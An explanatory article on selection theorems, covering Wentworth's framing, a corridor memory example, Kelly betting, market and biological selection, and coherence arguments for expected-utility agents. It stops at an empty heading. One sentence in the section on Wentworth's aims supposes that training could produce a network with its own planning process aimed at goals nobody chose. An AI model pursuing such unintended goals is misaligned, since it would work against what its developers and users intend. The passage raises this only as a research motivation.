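# Selection theorems for agents: what optimisation pressure implies about behaviour and internal structure

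## What is a selection theorem?

A selection theorem is a mathematical result about what systems must do, or must contain, if they have survived selection for performance. Natural selection, market competition and the training of a neural network all apply this kind of selection, discarding what does badly at something and keeping or copying what does well. Mathematicians and engineers have proved such results about bettors, controllers that hold a quantity steady, and software that learns by trial and error. Some of these results are decades older than the term "selection theorem".

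The name comes from John Wentworth, an independent researcher in AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems pursue what people intend. In *Selection Theorems* (2021), a post on the forum LessWrong, he defined a selection theorem as a result about which "agent type signatures" selection will favour in some broad class of environments. An agent is anything that takes in observations and chooses actions. The theorem need not mention selection. A proof that every strategy of some kind loses to a better one also counts, because one would expect a selection process to end up with the better one. Wentworth called the term a bad name in a 2022 podcast interview, AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*. The name has remained in use, and Nayebi (2026) put it in the subtitle of a conference paper, *What Capable Agents Must Know*.

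### Type signatures

In programming, a function's type signature states what kind of input it takes and what kind of output it returns. "Add 1" and "multiply by 2" are different functions with the same signature, since each turns a number into a number. Wentworth borrowed the term for agents and split it into three questions, which the bacterium *E. coli* can illustrate. It swims towards sugar, and Wentworth gives a simplified explanation of how in the AXRP interview.

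*Representation* concerns the parts of an agent and the mathematical object that describes each part. The bacterium tracks whether the sugar concentration has been rising or falling as it swims. A single varying number is enough to represent that, so we don't need to assume the bacterium has a map of the pool.

*Interfaces* are the inputs and outputs of those parts. For the bacterium, the input is sugar arriving at the cell surface, and the output is a choice between swimming on and tumbling into a random new direction. A mismatch between interfaces can make an otherwise competent agent fail. *Understanding Selection Theorems* (2022), a plain-language introduction, describes a hypothetical cleaning robot whose decision-maker produces English instructions when the wheels need motor commands, so the robot stands still and repeats "pick up mop".

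*Embedding* is the relation between the abstract description and the physical system. The bacterium's running number is a count of phosphate groups on a sensor molecule. Sugar adds groups, a steady process removes them, and another mechanism returns the count to its baseline when the concentration stops changing. The count is therefore high when sugar is rising and low when it is falling.

Biologists describe this cell as modelling its surroundings and pursuing a goal, but their equations for it describe a simple dynamical system, and they have no method for identifying a model or a goal in those equations. Wentworth wanted theorems that would provide such a method. In practice, a theorem assumes part of the type signature and derives another part. For example, the coherence theorems assume an agent that faces well-defined bets, and derive a probability for each outcome and a utility function,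 which assigns each outcome a number for how much the agent wants it.

### Policies, environments and regret

An environment is whatever the agent acts on, defined formally as a set of states and the probability $P(s' \mid s, a)$ of moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ when the agent takes action $a$. A policy is a rule that maps what the agent has observed, and its goal if it has one, to an action or to a probability for each action. In a fully observed environment, the agent sees the state itself, as a chess player sees the whole board. In a partially observed environment, it sees only a signal that depends on the state, and different states may produce the same signal. For example, a poker player can't see the other players' cards.

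Regret measures how far a policy falls short of the best achievable. If $V$ is the probability that a policy achieves its goal and $V^*$ is the highest probability any policy could reach, the normalised regret that Nayebi uses is

$$\delta = 1 - \frac{V}{V^*}.$$

A policy that succeeds 60% of the time where 80% is possible has a regret of 0.25. Success at one goal seldom implies much about a policy, so researchers usually judge it on a task family, meaning a set of goals or tests. Its regret on the family depends on whether they take the average or the worst case. A policy with no regret on nine tasks and total failure on the tenth has an average regret of 0.1 and a worst-case regret of 1.

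One strategy dominates another if it does at least as well on every criterion and better on at least one. Kim, in *Evolving Internal Memory for T-Maze Tasks in Noisy Environments*, used this idea to evolve robot controllers for both good performance and few memory states. A two-state controller therefore dominates a five-state controller that performs no better.

Most of the older theorems are about the best possible policies. In a follow-up post, *What Selection Theorems Do We Expect/Want?* (2021), Wentworth explained why he expected more from broad and robust optima. A broad optimum still performs well after small changes to its own parameters, such as a mutation in a genome. Evolution and gradient descent, the standard method of training neural networks, both move in small steps, so neither can reach a superb design surrounded by useless ones. A robust optimum still performs well after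 small changes to the environment. For example, a maze-runner that turns after exactly ten steps does perfectly in a corridor ten cells long but hits the wall in a corridor of eleven, while a runner that turns on seeing the junction copes with both. Real selection works from a limited sample of situations, and Wentworth expected the noise in that sample to favour the second runner.

### Pressure, environments, conclusion

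Every selection theorem combines a selection pressure, a class of environments in which the pressure operates, and a conclusion about the agents that survive it. The environments are part of the theorem's assumptions. They must be varied enough to include situations where the weakness in question hurts an agent's performance, since selection doesn't act against a flaw that has no effect. But the real setting must also include every situation the proof relies on, so requiring more variety makes the theorem harder to apply.

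The selection pressure may be a mechanism or only a criterion. A selection mechanism is a process that does the selecting, such as natural selection or gradient descent. A selection criterion is a condition that survivors meet, such as not being exploitable, with no account of what enforces it. Every mechanism implies some criterion, such as low error on the training data for a neural network. The coherence theorems start from a criterion and conclude that an agent from which nobody can extract a sure profit behaves like a maximiser of expected utility. Applying them to an animal or a program requires a separate argument that something in its history selected against exploitability. The Kelly criterion, a result about bettors who reinvest their winnings, is closer to a mechanism despite its name, because the growth of wealth does the selecting.

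Conclusions can also be either behavioural, about what a system does, or structural, about how it works inside. A behavioural conclusion that holds for one system holds for every system with the same inputs and outputs. For example, one program might multiply one-digit numbers by repeated addition, and another by looking up the answer in a stored table. They agree on every input, so no behavioural conclusion can tell them apart. The coherence theorems are behavioural, and Wentworth lists them that way. Their conclusion is that the agent acts as though it had a utility function, whether or not anything in it computes one. He hoped for structural theorems too, and in the follow-up post he named the internal structure of evolved agents as the problem that interested him most. Structural theorems are harder to prove because they need some assumptions about the agent's internal structure. A proof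 that considers only inputs and outputs can't establish how the agent works inside.

### A corridor with one cue

One small example includes all of these pieces. An agent starts at one end of a corridor, where a sign points left or right with equal probability. It walks to a junction at the far end, out of sight of the sign, and must turn the way the sign pointed. Machine-learning researchers call this task the T-maze. *Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains* (2025) describes a version in which the agent's observations no longer include the sign's direction once it leaves the first cell.

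Let $q_L$ be the probability that the agent turns left after a left sign, and $q_R$ the probability that it turns left after a right sign. Its success rate is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,q_L + \tfrac{1}{2}\,(1 - q_R) \;=\; \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,(q_L - q_R).$$

A policy that keeps no trace of the sign behaves the same way whichever sign it saw, so $q_L = q_R$ and it succeeds half the time, whether it always turns left, always turns right or tosses a coin. A policy that keeps one bit, the answer to a single yes-or-no question, can reach $q_L = 1$ and $q_R = 0$ and never fail. In the T-maze in *MATE* (2026), the best policy likewise has an expected return of 1.0, and the best policy that reacts only to its current observation has 0.5.

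A pass mark above 50% success removes every policy that keeps no trace of the sign. A higher mark requires a more reliable trace. For example, 90% success needs a gap $q_L - q_R$ of at least 0.8. This is already a selection theorem. The pass mark is the selection pressure, the corridor with its two possible signs is the class of environments, and the conclusion is that the sign the agent saw must still make a difference when it reaches the junction.

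The result depends on both assumptions. If the sign points left four times out of five, a policy that always turns left succeeds 80% of the time, and only a pass mark above 80% removes it. If the sign always points left, that policy always succeeds, so no pass mark removes it. The pass mark is also a criterion that a real mechanism can only approximate. Suppose a tester runs each policy down the original corridor ten times, with a fresh sign each time, and keeps those that succeed at least six times. A policy that ignores the sign has a 386/1024 chance of passing, or about 38%. If the tester requires ten successes, the chance falls to 1 in 1,024.

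The theorem does not specify how a surviving agent carries the bit. One agent may hold it in memory. Another may keep its memory empty and use its position instead, walking along the left wall after a left sign and the right wall after a right sign, then turning towards whichever wall it is touching.

Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained simulated robots to imitate an expert in *Minimal Recurrent Behavioral Memory for Imitation under Partial Observability*. They point out that a policy can store the information it needs in the robot's pose, and they probe the robot's body to detect this. Memory inside the agent can also take different forms. In *Neuromodulation of Reactive Sensorimotor Mappings as a Short-Term Memory Mechanism* (2002), Ziemke and Thieme evolved networks to steer a simulated robot through six versions of the corridor task. Their networks bridged the delay by changing their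 connection weights, whereas short-term memory is usually assumed to consist of neural activity that persists through the delay.

The trace can also lie outside the agent, like the folded corner of a page. In *Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary*, Martin, Mince and colleagues (2026) had simple learning agents search a grid for a goal, with or without a visible path to it. An agent that could see the shortest path collected more reward with 16 adjustable weights per action than an agent that couldn't see it did with 64. The path was in the environment from the start, so the result shows that marks in the world can substitute for capacity in the agent, but it doesn't show an agent storing its own cue there.

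To draw a conclusion about internal memory, one has to close these outside routes. If the agent must walk down the centre line, and everything it senses at the junction is identical after either sign, then only its internal state can carry the difference. A policy that aliases the two histories (treats them as the same in memory) is then back to 50%. Li and colleagues did something similar by building policies whose only link from one moment to the next was a discrete code that they could measure. On a standard memory test, which shows the agent one or more bits and asks for one of them after a delay, 87 of 192 training runs produced a policy that passed their checks, and all 87 carried the required number of bits halfway through the delay. As they note, this is expected, because a policy that had lost the information could not have passed. None of the 32 runs that had to hold two or three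 bits over a delay of 100 steps passed. Such failures are compatible with a selection theorem, which describes the policies that pass but doesn't guarantee that training will find one.

### What Wentworth hoped to learn

In an exchange with the alignment researcher Rohin Shah under the post, Wentworth ranked three uses for selection theorems. The first is studying human values. Software that tries to infer what people want from how they behave needs a prior assumption about what form wants take. The standard assumption is a utility function, which he thinks is wrong for humans. Because evolution selected humans, a theorem about what evolution selects for could supply a better one. The second use is understanding goals that designers instil by accident. Training may produce a network that contains its own planning process, aimed at something nobody chose, and a theorem might identify which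 training pressures cause this and what to look for inside the network. The third is helping designers choose architectures deliberately.

Charlie Steiner, another commenter, doubted the first use. People can model a human as holding beliefs that are simply true or false, as holding probabilities, or in some other way, and Steiner saw no reason not to pick whichever model suits the purpose. Wentworth answered that the system under study may not fit the chosen format. For example, if a quantity is equally likely to be 0 or 10, a single best estimate gives 5, a value that never occurs. This shows that some formats mislead, but proving that selection leaves only one format that doesn't would require the theorems Wentworth was asking for.

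Shah thought it plausible that the work would give a better picture of how AI systems will behave, but he did not expect a theorem that derives catastrophe from intelligence alone. He was more excited about studying particular routes to advanced AI.

The post *Selection Theorems* suggests that contributors start from a regularity in nature and look for the general result behind it. For example, animals that stay fixed in one place rarely evolve brains, and a theorem about agents might explain why. Progress was slow at first. A couple of years later, the commenter Thomas Kwa remarked that he had seen little research on selection theorems and wondered whether the problem was too hard for the field at the time. Work has since picked up, and Nayebi credits Wentworth for the style of argument.

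### Is "agent" the right word?

The most developed criticism came from a supporter, the pseudonymous LessWrong member DragonGod, in a review of Wentworth's post. DragonGod compared selection theorems to a result about sorting. Five items can be arranged in 120 orders, and each comparison of two items at best halves the number of orders still possible, so any method that sorts by comparing pairs needs at least seven comparisons in the worst case. This bound applies to every such method, including those not yet invented. DragonGod hoped for equally general guarantees about AI systems, and thought that the word "agent" was an obstacle to finding them.

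DragonGod objected that some powerful systems don't look much like agents, giving the example of a base language model, which has learned only to predict text and has had no further training as an assistant. One can describe a calculator as an agent too, but the description doesn't help predict what the calculator will do. If the AI systems that matter most turn out not to be much like agents, theorems that presuppose an agent won't apply to them. DragonGod proposed studying "artifacts" instead, meaning anything that an optimisation process produces. Natural selection produced the human brain, human design produced quicksort, and Newton's method produces 1.41421356237 as an approximation to the square root of 2. "Constructor theorems" would reason from an objective to the properties of the artifacts that optimising for it produces, and "artifact theorems" would reason from an artifact back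 to the objective it was optimised for.

This objection has most force against theorems about utilities or preferences, which already assume part of the agent's structure. It has less force against the corridor result, which requires a policy and a pass mark but no goals, and so applies to a language model as well as to a mouse. The proposed remedy would weaken the theorems, though. It is hard to think of an interesting property that a brain must share with a twelve-digit number, so a theorem that covers both will conclude little about either. DragonGod also suggested that two optimisation processes with the same objective, space of candidates and power are interchangeable for these purposes. This is hard to reconcile with Wentworth's point about broad optima. An exhaustive search will find an isolated peak that evolution, climbing in small steps, would never reach, so the result can depend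 on the search method as well as the objective.

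## Which bettors survive repeated competition?

Repeated betting doesn't need a tester to set a pass mark, as the corridor did, because reinvested winnings compound and determine who ends up with most of the wealth. John Kelly of Bell Labs worked out the mathematics in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate* (1956). He imagined a gambler with a private wire that reports baseball results while other people are still taking bets on the games. The teams are evenly matched, the bets pay even money, and noise garbles some of the reports. Suppose the wire is right 60% of the time.

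### The Kelly criterion

Say the gambler stakes a fraction $f$ of current wealth on every game. A win multiplies wealth by $1+f$ and a loss multiplies it by $1-f$, so each bet adds an independent step to the logarithm of wealth. Over many bets the share of wins approaches 0.6, and the average growth in log wealth per bet approaches

$$g(f) = 0.6\ln(1+f) + 0.4\ln(1-f).$$

The slope of this curve is zero where $0.6/(1+f) = 0.4/(1-f)$, which gives $f = 0.2$. For any win probability $p$ above one half, the best stake is $2p-1$. In the table below, each bettor starts with 1 unit, and "typical" means exactly 60 wins in 100 bets.

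| Stake | Growth in log wealth per bet | Typical wealth after 100 bets | Expected wealth after 100 bets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.015 | 4.5 | 7.2 |
| 20% | 0.020 | 7.5 | 50.5 |
| 40% | −0.002 | 0.78 | 2,200 |
| 100% | −∞ | 0 | 83 million |

The bettor who stakes 40% slowly loses money even though every bet is favourable. Staking everything maximises expected wealth, but that expectation comes entirely from the shrinking chance of winning every bet. After ten bets, the all-in bettor has a 0.6% chance of holding 1,024 units and otherwise has nothing. If the betting continues indefinitely, the bettor is eventually ruined with probability one.

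Kelly showed that the bettor who stakes 20% will, with probability one, eventually get ahead of a bettor who stakes any other fixed fraction, and stay ahead. The logarithm comes from compounding, not from how the gambler feels about money, so the result depends on reinvestment. Kelly also considered a gambler whose wife lets him bet one dollar a week but not reinvest his winnings. His winnings then add up instead of multiplying, and if he puts the whole dollar on the bet with the highest expected return, he comes out ahead of anyone who divides it differently.

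*On the Extensive Number of Plays to Achieve Superior Performance* also warns that "eventually" can be a long time, especially when the bets are risky. Selection almost immediately removes bettors who stake everything, but it takes far longer to separate two sensible ones. In the example above, a cautious bettor who stakes 10% still has about a 30% chance of being ahead of the Kelly bettor after 100 bets, and about 6% after 1,000.

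We can also describe the 20% stake as a way of splitting all the money between the two teams, which will be useful for markets and for biology. A gambler with \$100 could put \$60 on the team the wire names and \$40 on its opponent. At even money this leaves \$120 or \$80, the same as a \$20 stake would. Kelly proved that when the bookmaker takes no cut, a gambler maximises growth by spreading all of the money over the outcomes in proportion to their probabilities, whatever the odds.

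### Traders who bet against one another

Kelly's gambler faces fixed odds, but in a market the odds depend on what the other bettors do. The idea that markets drive out foolish bettors is old in economics. Milton Friedman argued in 1953 that economists may assume firms maximise profit because competition removes the firms that don't. Tjalling Koopmans replied that if selection is the reason for the assumption, economists should model the selection. *Market Selection and Asset Pricing* (Blume and Easley, 2008) recounts this exchange and surveys the results of modelling selection.

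Their simplest model has two possible states of the world in each period, A and B, and a security for each that pays out only if its state occurs. Every trader consumes the same fraction of wealth and invests the rest. The traders have logarithmic utility, so each of them behaves like Kelly's gambler, and trader $i$, who thinks A has probability $\rho_i$, puts a fraction $\rho_i$ of the investment on A. If $r_i$ is trader $i$'s share of total wealth, the price of security A works out as the average belief weighted by wealth, $q = \sum_i r_i\rho_i$. When A occurs, the trader's share becomes

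$$r_i' = \frac{r_i\,\rho_i}{q}.$$

This is Bayes' rule, the formula for revising the probability of a hypothesis in the light of evidence. The old wealth share stands where the prior probability would be, and $\rho_i$ is the probability that the hypothesis gave to what happened. Wealth therefore moves between traders just as a statistician's confidence would move between rival hypotheses. (This model is a special case, since markets in general need not behave like a single agent.)

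Suppose the true probability of A is 0.6, and two traders start with equal wealth, one believing 0.6 and the other 0.5. Each A multiplies the ratio of their wealth by 0.6/0.5 = 1.2, and each B multiplies it by 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. After 100 rounds with 60 As, the ratio is $1.2^{60} \times 0.8^{40}$, or about 7.5. The better-informed trader then owns 88% of the wealth, and the price of A has risen from 0.55 to 0.588. Because the number of As varies by chance, the trader with the wrong belief still has about an 18% chance of being ahead after 100 rounds.

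What counts in the long run is relative entropy, a measure of how far a belief lies from the truth. If $\rho(s)$ is the true probability of state $s$ and $\rho_i(s)$ the trader's, it is

$$I(\rho_i) = \sum_s \rho(s)\ln\frac{\rho(s)}{\rho_i(s)}.$$

With a true probability of 0.6, a belief of 0.5 has a relative entropy of 0.0201 and a belief of 0.7 has 0.0226. If only these two traders are in the market, the one who believes 0.5 slowly gains all the wealth. The price starts at the average of their beliefs, 0.6, which is correct, but selection makes it less accurate by moving it to 0.5, where it stays. Blume and Easley (2006) concluded in a conference draft, *The Market Organism*, that the market can be no better informed than its fittest trader.

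### When the best-informed trader loses

Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, proved a much more general result, without assuming logarithmic utility. It requires complete markets, meaning that traders can bet on every possible state, and a total supply of goods that stays within fixed limits. When states are independent draws, as in the example, each trader's prospects depend on a survival index,

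$$s_i = \ln\beta_i - I(\rho_i),$$

where the discount factor $\beta_i$ is the weight the trader gives to the next period relative to this one. Any trader whose index is below the highest in the market vanishes, in the sense that the trader's consumption goes to zero. If everyone is equally patient and somebody has correct beliefs, prices converge to the true probabilities. But patience can make up for error. A trader who correctly believes 0.6 and has a discount factor of 0.95 will lose to one who believes 0.5 and has a discount factor of 0.97.

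The index contains no term for attitudes to risk, whereas Kelly's result singles out maximising the expected logarithm of wealth. The results differ because traders in this model also choose how much to save, while Kelly's gamblers reinvest everything. When Blume and Easley let traders follow arbitrary rules for saving and investing, the Kelly rule combined with the highest savings rate wins. Some rational investors can then lose out to traders whose rules no rational person would choose.

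Learning the truth doesn't guarantee survival either. Among equally patient traders who all learn it by Bayes' rule, those with more parameters to estimate learn more slowly and do not survive. With logarithmic utility, one superfluous parameter reduces a trader's wealth, relative to a rival without it, by a factor that grows roughly as the square root of the number of rounds. This selection favours simpler models only when they include the truth.

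The result can fail when markets are incomplete. In one of Blume and Easley's examples, the only asset doubles the money put into it. One trader knows this, and another always expects it to triple the money. Both save more when they expect a higher return, so the optimist saves three-eighths of wealth each period and the realist one quarter. The realist starts with half of their combined wealth and has 2.5% of it nine periods later. The realist could profit from the optimist's mistake if they could trade a security that paid out only when the asset tripled the money, but no such security exists. Blume and Easley admit that the example is contrived, but real markets are also incomplete, so the survival of a group of investors is weak evidence that their beliefs are accurate.

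### Populations that hedge their bets

In biology, the number of descendants takes the place of wealth. It also compounds, and a season with no surviving offspring ends a lineage just as a lost all-in bet ruins a gambler. Desert annual plants face this risk because a seed that germinates in a drought year dies without reproducing. Some of their seeds wait a year or more to germinate, which biologists call bet-hedging. In bacterial persistence, a few cells in a colony lie dormant and can survive an antibiotic that kills the rest. *Information and fitness in two-state systems* lists this among the experimental evidence for bet-hedging.

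Brennan and Lo (2011), in *The Origin of Behavior*, gave a numerical example that matches Kelly's gamble. Each individual chooses between two actions. In 60% of generations action *a* yields three offspring and action *b* none, and in the other 40% it is the other way round. Always choosing *a* gives the most offspring on average, 1.8 per individual, but the first bad generation wipes out every lineage that does so. If each member of a lineage chooses *a* with probability $f$, the lineage's log growth rate is

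$$\ln 3 + 0.6\ln f + 0.4\ln(1-f),$$

which is highest at $f = 0.6$. This lineage grows by a factor of about 1.53 per generation and comes to dominate the population.

Brennan and Lo suggest this as an origin of probability matching, which has puzzled economists. People asked to guess the tosses of a coin that lands heads 60% of the time tend to guess heads about 60% of the time, though always guessing heads would be right more often. Experimenters have reported similar behaviour in ants, bees, fish and pigeons.

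Exact matching requires that a wrong choice leaves no offspring. If it leaves one, the best $f$ rises to 0.7, and if it leaves two, the best lineage always chooses *a*. Brennan and Lo use this sensitivity to explain why experiments don't always find matching. But it also makes the theory hard to test, because nobody knows how much wrong choices reduced the number of offspring left by the ancestors of the people guessing coin tosses. The model therefore shows only that selection could produce matching.

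The example also assumes that a bad generation is bad for everyone. If each individual's luck is independent, a large lineage that always chooses *a* reliably grows by a factor of 1.8 and beats the hedgers. (In a small lineage, chance alone can still remove the better type through genetic drift.) Independent luck doesn't protect all-in gamblers in the same way, because a gambler has one pile of money and loses it all at once, while a growing lineage keeps spreading its risk as each newborn makes a fresh choice. Blume and Easley make a related point against the claim that overconfident traders can thrive as a group even though each of them fails. In their model, the group's share of wealth also goes to zero with any finite number of traders.

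### What a forecast is worth

If seeds could sense something that predicts rain, they could adjust how many of them germinate. Donaldson-Matasci, Bergstrom and Lachmann (2010), in *The fitness value of information*, define the value of such a cue as the increase it allows in a lineage's long-term growth rate. They compare this with mutual information, which measures how much the cue reduces uncertainty about the environment. Writing $H(E) = -\sum_e p(e)\ln p(e)$ for the uncertainty about environment $E$, and $H(E \mid C)$ for what remains after the organism observes cue $C$, the mutual information is

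$$I(E;C) = H(E) - H(E \mid C).$$

When only organisms that match their environment survive, the log growth a cue adds equals the information it carries. This equality was also Kelly's main result. In Brennan and Lo's example, a perfect forecast would let every individual have three offspring in every generation, so the growth factor would rise from 1.53 to 3. Log growth would rise by 0.673, which is exactly the uncertainty of a 60/40 environment. If the two environments were equally likely and the cue were right 60% of the time, it would add 0.020 to log growth per generation, as much as Kelly's wire added per bet for the gambler.

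When mismatched organisms can also reproduce, mutual information is only an upper limit on what a cue is worth. For example, if a wrong choice still leaves two offspring, the perfect forecast is worth 0.162. This limit applies to cues that the whole population shares. Kobayashi and Sughiyama (2019), in *Fitness Gain of Individually Sensed Information by Cells*, proved that a signal which each cell senses separately is worth more on average than its mutual information, because selection favours the cells that happen to get better readings.

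### Samuelson's objection

Some writers took Kelly's result to mean that any other way of investing is irrational. The economist Paul Samuelson spent decades opposing them. In *The “Fallacy” of Maximizing the Geometric Mean in Long Sequences* (1971), he argued that maximising long-run growth does not even approximately maximise the expected utility of final wealth, however long the sequence. Someone who values each extra unit of money equally should prefer the all-in strategy in the table, with its expected wealth of 83 million, and adding more bets strengthens that preference. Samuelson accepted the mathematics. He granted in *Why We Should Not Make Mean Log of Wealth Big* that the log bettor would almost certainly beat him in the end, but he didn't share the log bettor's taste for risk.

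William Ziemba, who has long promoted Kelly betting, reports a simulation of its risks and rewards in *A response to Professor Paul A. Samuelson's objections to Kelly capital growth* (2016). The simulation has 1,000 runs of 700 bets, and each bet has an expected profit of 14%. Starting from \$1,000, the Kelly bettor finished with more than \$100,000 in 166 runs, while a bettor staking half as much did so in only one. But the Kelly bettor also failed to finish ahead in 130 runs, compared with 46 for the half-stake bettor, and ended the worst run with \$18. Ziemba accepts that Samuelson's points are theoretically correct but still recommends the strategy to investors who understand the risk.

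Wentworth takes Kelly's theorem as a prediction about which bettors will be selected and says that it gives nobody a reason to want log wealth, so his reading doesn't depend on settling this dispute. If Samuelson and a Kelly bettor both reinvest for long enough, the Kelly bettor will own nearly everything, but Samuelson will have made no mistake by his own standards. The prediction is also only about behaviour. A plant can germinate the right proportion of its seeds without estimating the chance of rain, and a trader who invests like a log maximiser may be following a rule of thumb.

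Firms, too, can serve their purpose well and still fail to survive. Blume and Easley cite a model by Dutta and Radner in which firms that maximise the expected discounted dividends they pay their owners almost surely fail in finite time, while firms that follow certain other rules have a chance of lasting forever. After long enough, practically all surviving firms could be ones that did not maximise these dividends.

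## Does selection favour agents that maximise expected utility?

Kelly's theorem singles out one utility function, the logarithm of wealth, for bettors who reinvest everything. People use the coherence theorems to conclude that any agent that has survived selection will act as though it maximises the expected value of some utility function. This conclusion covers many more agents than Kelly's theorem but doesn't specify the utility function. An action's expected utility is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by the probability the agent gives to each.

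The argument has two premises. An agent that doesn't behave like an expected-utility maximiser must follow a dominated strategy, and selection removes agents that follow dominated strategies. Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, credits the computer scientist Steve Omohundro with first sketching the argument and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, with developing it. Bales thinks both premises fail.

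### Pumping money out of an agent

Arbital's *Coherence theorems* repeats an example from Omohundro. Someone prefers San Francisco to San Jose, Oakland to San Francisco, and San Jose to Oakland. Suppose they will pay \$20 for a taxi to a city they prefer, and they start in San Jose with \$100. They have \$80 left after riding to San Francisco, \$60 after going on to Oakland, and \$40 after returning to San Jose. They are back where they started with \$60 less, so staying at home dominates the trip. Philosophers call such a sequence a money pump.

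This pump works only against preferences that run in a circle, and an expected-utility maximiser has to satisfy more than that. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent behaves like one exactly when its preferences meet four conditions:

- *Completeness*: for any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- *Transitivity*: if it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, then it likes A at least as much as C.
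- *Independence*: if it prefers A to B, it also prefers a gamble that might yield A to the same gamble with B in A's place.
- *Continuity*: if it prefers A to B and B to C, it will swap B for a gamble between A and C when C is unlikely enough, and keep B when C is likely enough.

Their theorem isn't about exploitation, so turning it into a coherence argument requires a money pump against violations of each condition. Bales points out that nobody has found one for continuity. The closest case is an agent that will pay a penny to avoid any risk of C, however small. This agent gets something it wants for its penny, so it suffers no guaranteed loss, though the trade may look foolish. One can deal with this gap by treating continuity as a simplifying assumption, but completeness is a bigger problem.

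### The complete class theorem

Abraham Wald's complete class theorem comes closest to what the argument needs, because it deals directly with dominated strategies. In its simplest form there are $n$ possible states of the world and finitely many policies, and the agent may also choose between policies at random. Let $u_i(\pi)$ be the expected utility of policy $\pi$ in state $i$. Then $\pi$ is undominated if and only if there are probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_n$, all greater than zero, for which $\pi$ maximises

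$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i\,u_i(\pi).$$

For example, take a farmer who cares only about tonnes harvested and doesn't know whether the season will be wet or dry.

| Crop | Wet season | Dry season |
|---|---|---|
| Rice | 10 | 0 |
| Millet | 4 | 6 |
| Maize | 5 | 2 |
| Half rice, half millet | 7 | 3 |

A field split between rice and millet dominates maize, although neither crop does so alone. The theorem therefore implies that maize is never the best choice, whatever the probability $p$ of a wet season. On average, maize yields $2 + 3p$, rice $10p$ and millet $6 - 2p$. Maize yields at least as much as rice only if $p$ is at most 2/7, and at least as much as millet only if $p$ is at least 4/5, and no value of $p$ meets both conditions.

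The theorem derives the farmer's probabilities but takes the utilities in the table as given. Assigning every outcome a number already makes the farmer's preferences complete and transitive. The derived probabilities may also be badly wrong. A farmer who plants only millet where nine seasons in ten are wet is undominated, but harvests 4.2 tonnes on average when rice would give 9. Selection for large harvests would remove that farmer, just as compounding removes the all-in bettor. Maximising some expected utility is therefore not enough to survive, but it may still be necessary.

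### What the argument takes for granted

Wentworth has pointed out that the coherence theorems assume a lot about the agent's situation, including a fixed set of outcomes that the agent can bet on. Bales notes that if an observer may describe outcomes as finely as they like, any behaviour maximises some utility function. The taxi passenger, for example, might value going round in a circle. *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2024) rules this out by letting the agent value only the state of the world at one final time. Even then, if an agent values all final states equally, anything it does maximises its utility.

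There must also be a resource like money, which the agent can always use and doesn't value for its own sake. The round trip is a loss because the passenger had other uses for \$60 and didn't value the taxi rides themselves. The agent must also have no internal state that changes its preferences. If the passenger tires of any city after a week, paying to move each week is sensible. Finally, the preferences must be complete, and the selection process must be able to find the strategy that dominates.

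### Committees and markets

In *Why Subagents?*, Wentworth (2019) illustrates incomplete preferences with a committee of two that swaps one pizza for another only if neither member objects. One member wants pepperoni and the other wants mushrooms. The committee will swap a plain cheese pizza for one with either topping, and a pizza with either topping for one with both. But if it has a pepperoni pizza and is offered a mushroom one, or the reverse, it keeps the one it has.

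Nobody can money-pump this committee, because it only accepts swaps that at least one member prefers and no member likes less. Yet no utility function describes its preferences. Such a function would have to give pepperoni and mushroom equal utility, so the committee should trade its pepperoni for a slightly larger mushroom pizza, but the pepperoni lover would still object.

Wentworth shows more generally that any preferences without cycles over finitely many options match those of some committee that requires unanimity. The construction places each option on several scales, so that the agent prefers one option to another exactly when the first is higher on every scale. Each scale is one committee member's utility function. The pizzas need two scales, with cheese at (0, 0), pepperoni at (2, 1), mushroom at (1, 2) and both toppings at (3, 3).

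Markets are his main example. The distribution of wealth among traders is an internal state, so a market can hold different portfolios at the same prices depending on its history. Traders don't agree to redistribute their own wealth, so the market as a whole has no preference between distributions. (A market made up entirely of Kelly bettors is an exception and behaves like a single maximiser.) Selection for being hard to exploit therefore allows a system with several utility functions and no overall one.

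The 2019 argument covers only choices without uncertainty. Wentworth conjectured that, under uncertainty, an undominated system will behave like a committee of expected-utility maximisers, but he did not prove it. Nau (2006) had already proved something similar in *The shape of incomplete preferences*. If one drops completeness from a standard set of axioms, a set of expected utilities, rather than a single one, represents the agent's preferences. But Nau assumes the remaining axioms, while the conjecture assumes the absence of dominated strategies, so his result does not by itself prove the conjecture.

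### An agent that can't compare

In 2023 the philosopher Elliott Thornley argued that no theorem establishes what people had claimed the coherence theorems show. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem and its relatives start from axioms and don't involve domination. The Dutch book theorems concern bets that guarantee a loss, but they constrain an agent's beliefs, not its preferences. The complete class theorem assumes that the agent's preferences are complete. The coherence argument therefore depends on whether a money pump can force an agent to have complete preferences.

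Thornley (2025) gives an example of incomplete preferences in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*. Someone prefers mint ice cream with chocolate chips to plain mint, but has no preference between pistachio and either kind of mint. If they were indifferent between pistachio and plain mint, they would prefer mint with chocolate chips to pistachio, so their lack of preference isn't indifference.

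A money pump against this person has two steps. The person holds A, and a trader offers to swap it for B. Having no preference, the person may accept. The trader then offers to swap B for A-minus, and the person may accept again. A person who accepts both trades ends up with plain mint, but could have kept the chocolate chips by refusing to trade.

But the person's preferences don't require either swap, whereas the taxi passenger prefers to take every ride. Thornley's agent can protect itself by never taking an option worse than one it has already turned down. After swapping A for B, it refuses to swap B for A-minus. Refusing doesn't go against its preferences, since it doesn't prefer A-minus to B. Thornley argued that this rule protects the agent from every money pump for completeness, provided the agent knows what trades are coming and its strict preferences are transitive.

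Rohin Shah replied with a small coherence theorem. If an agent has a price for every switch from one possible world to another, and nobody can pump money out of it, then its preferences contain no cycle of three. Thornley accepted the proof but pointed out that ruling out cycles falls well short of showing that the agent maximises expected utility. Shah agreed that the set-up implicitly assumed completeness, because an agent with a price for every switch can already compare any two worlds. Their remaining disagreement was mostly about what to call a coherence theorem.

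### Contracts that close the gap

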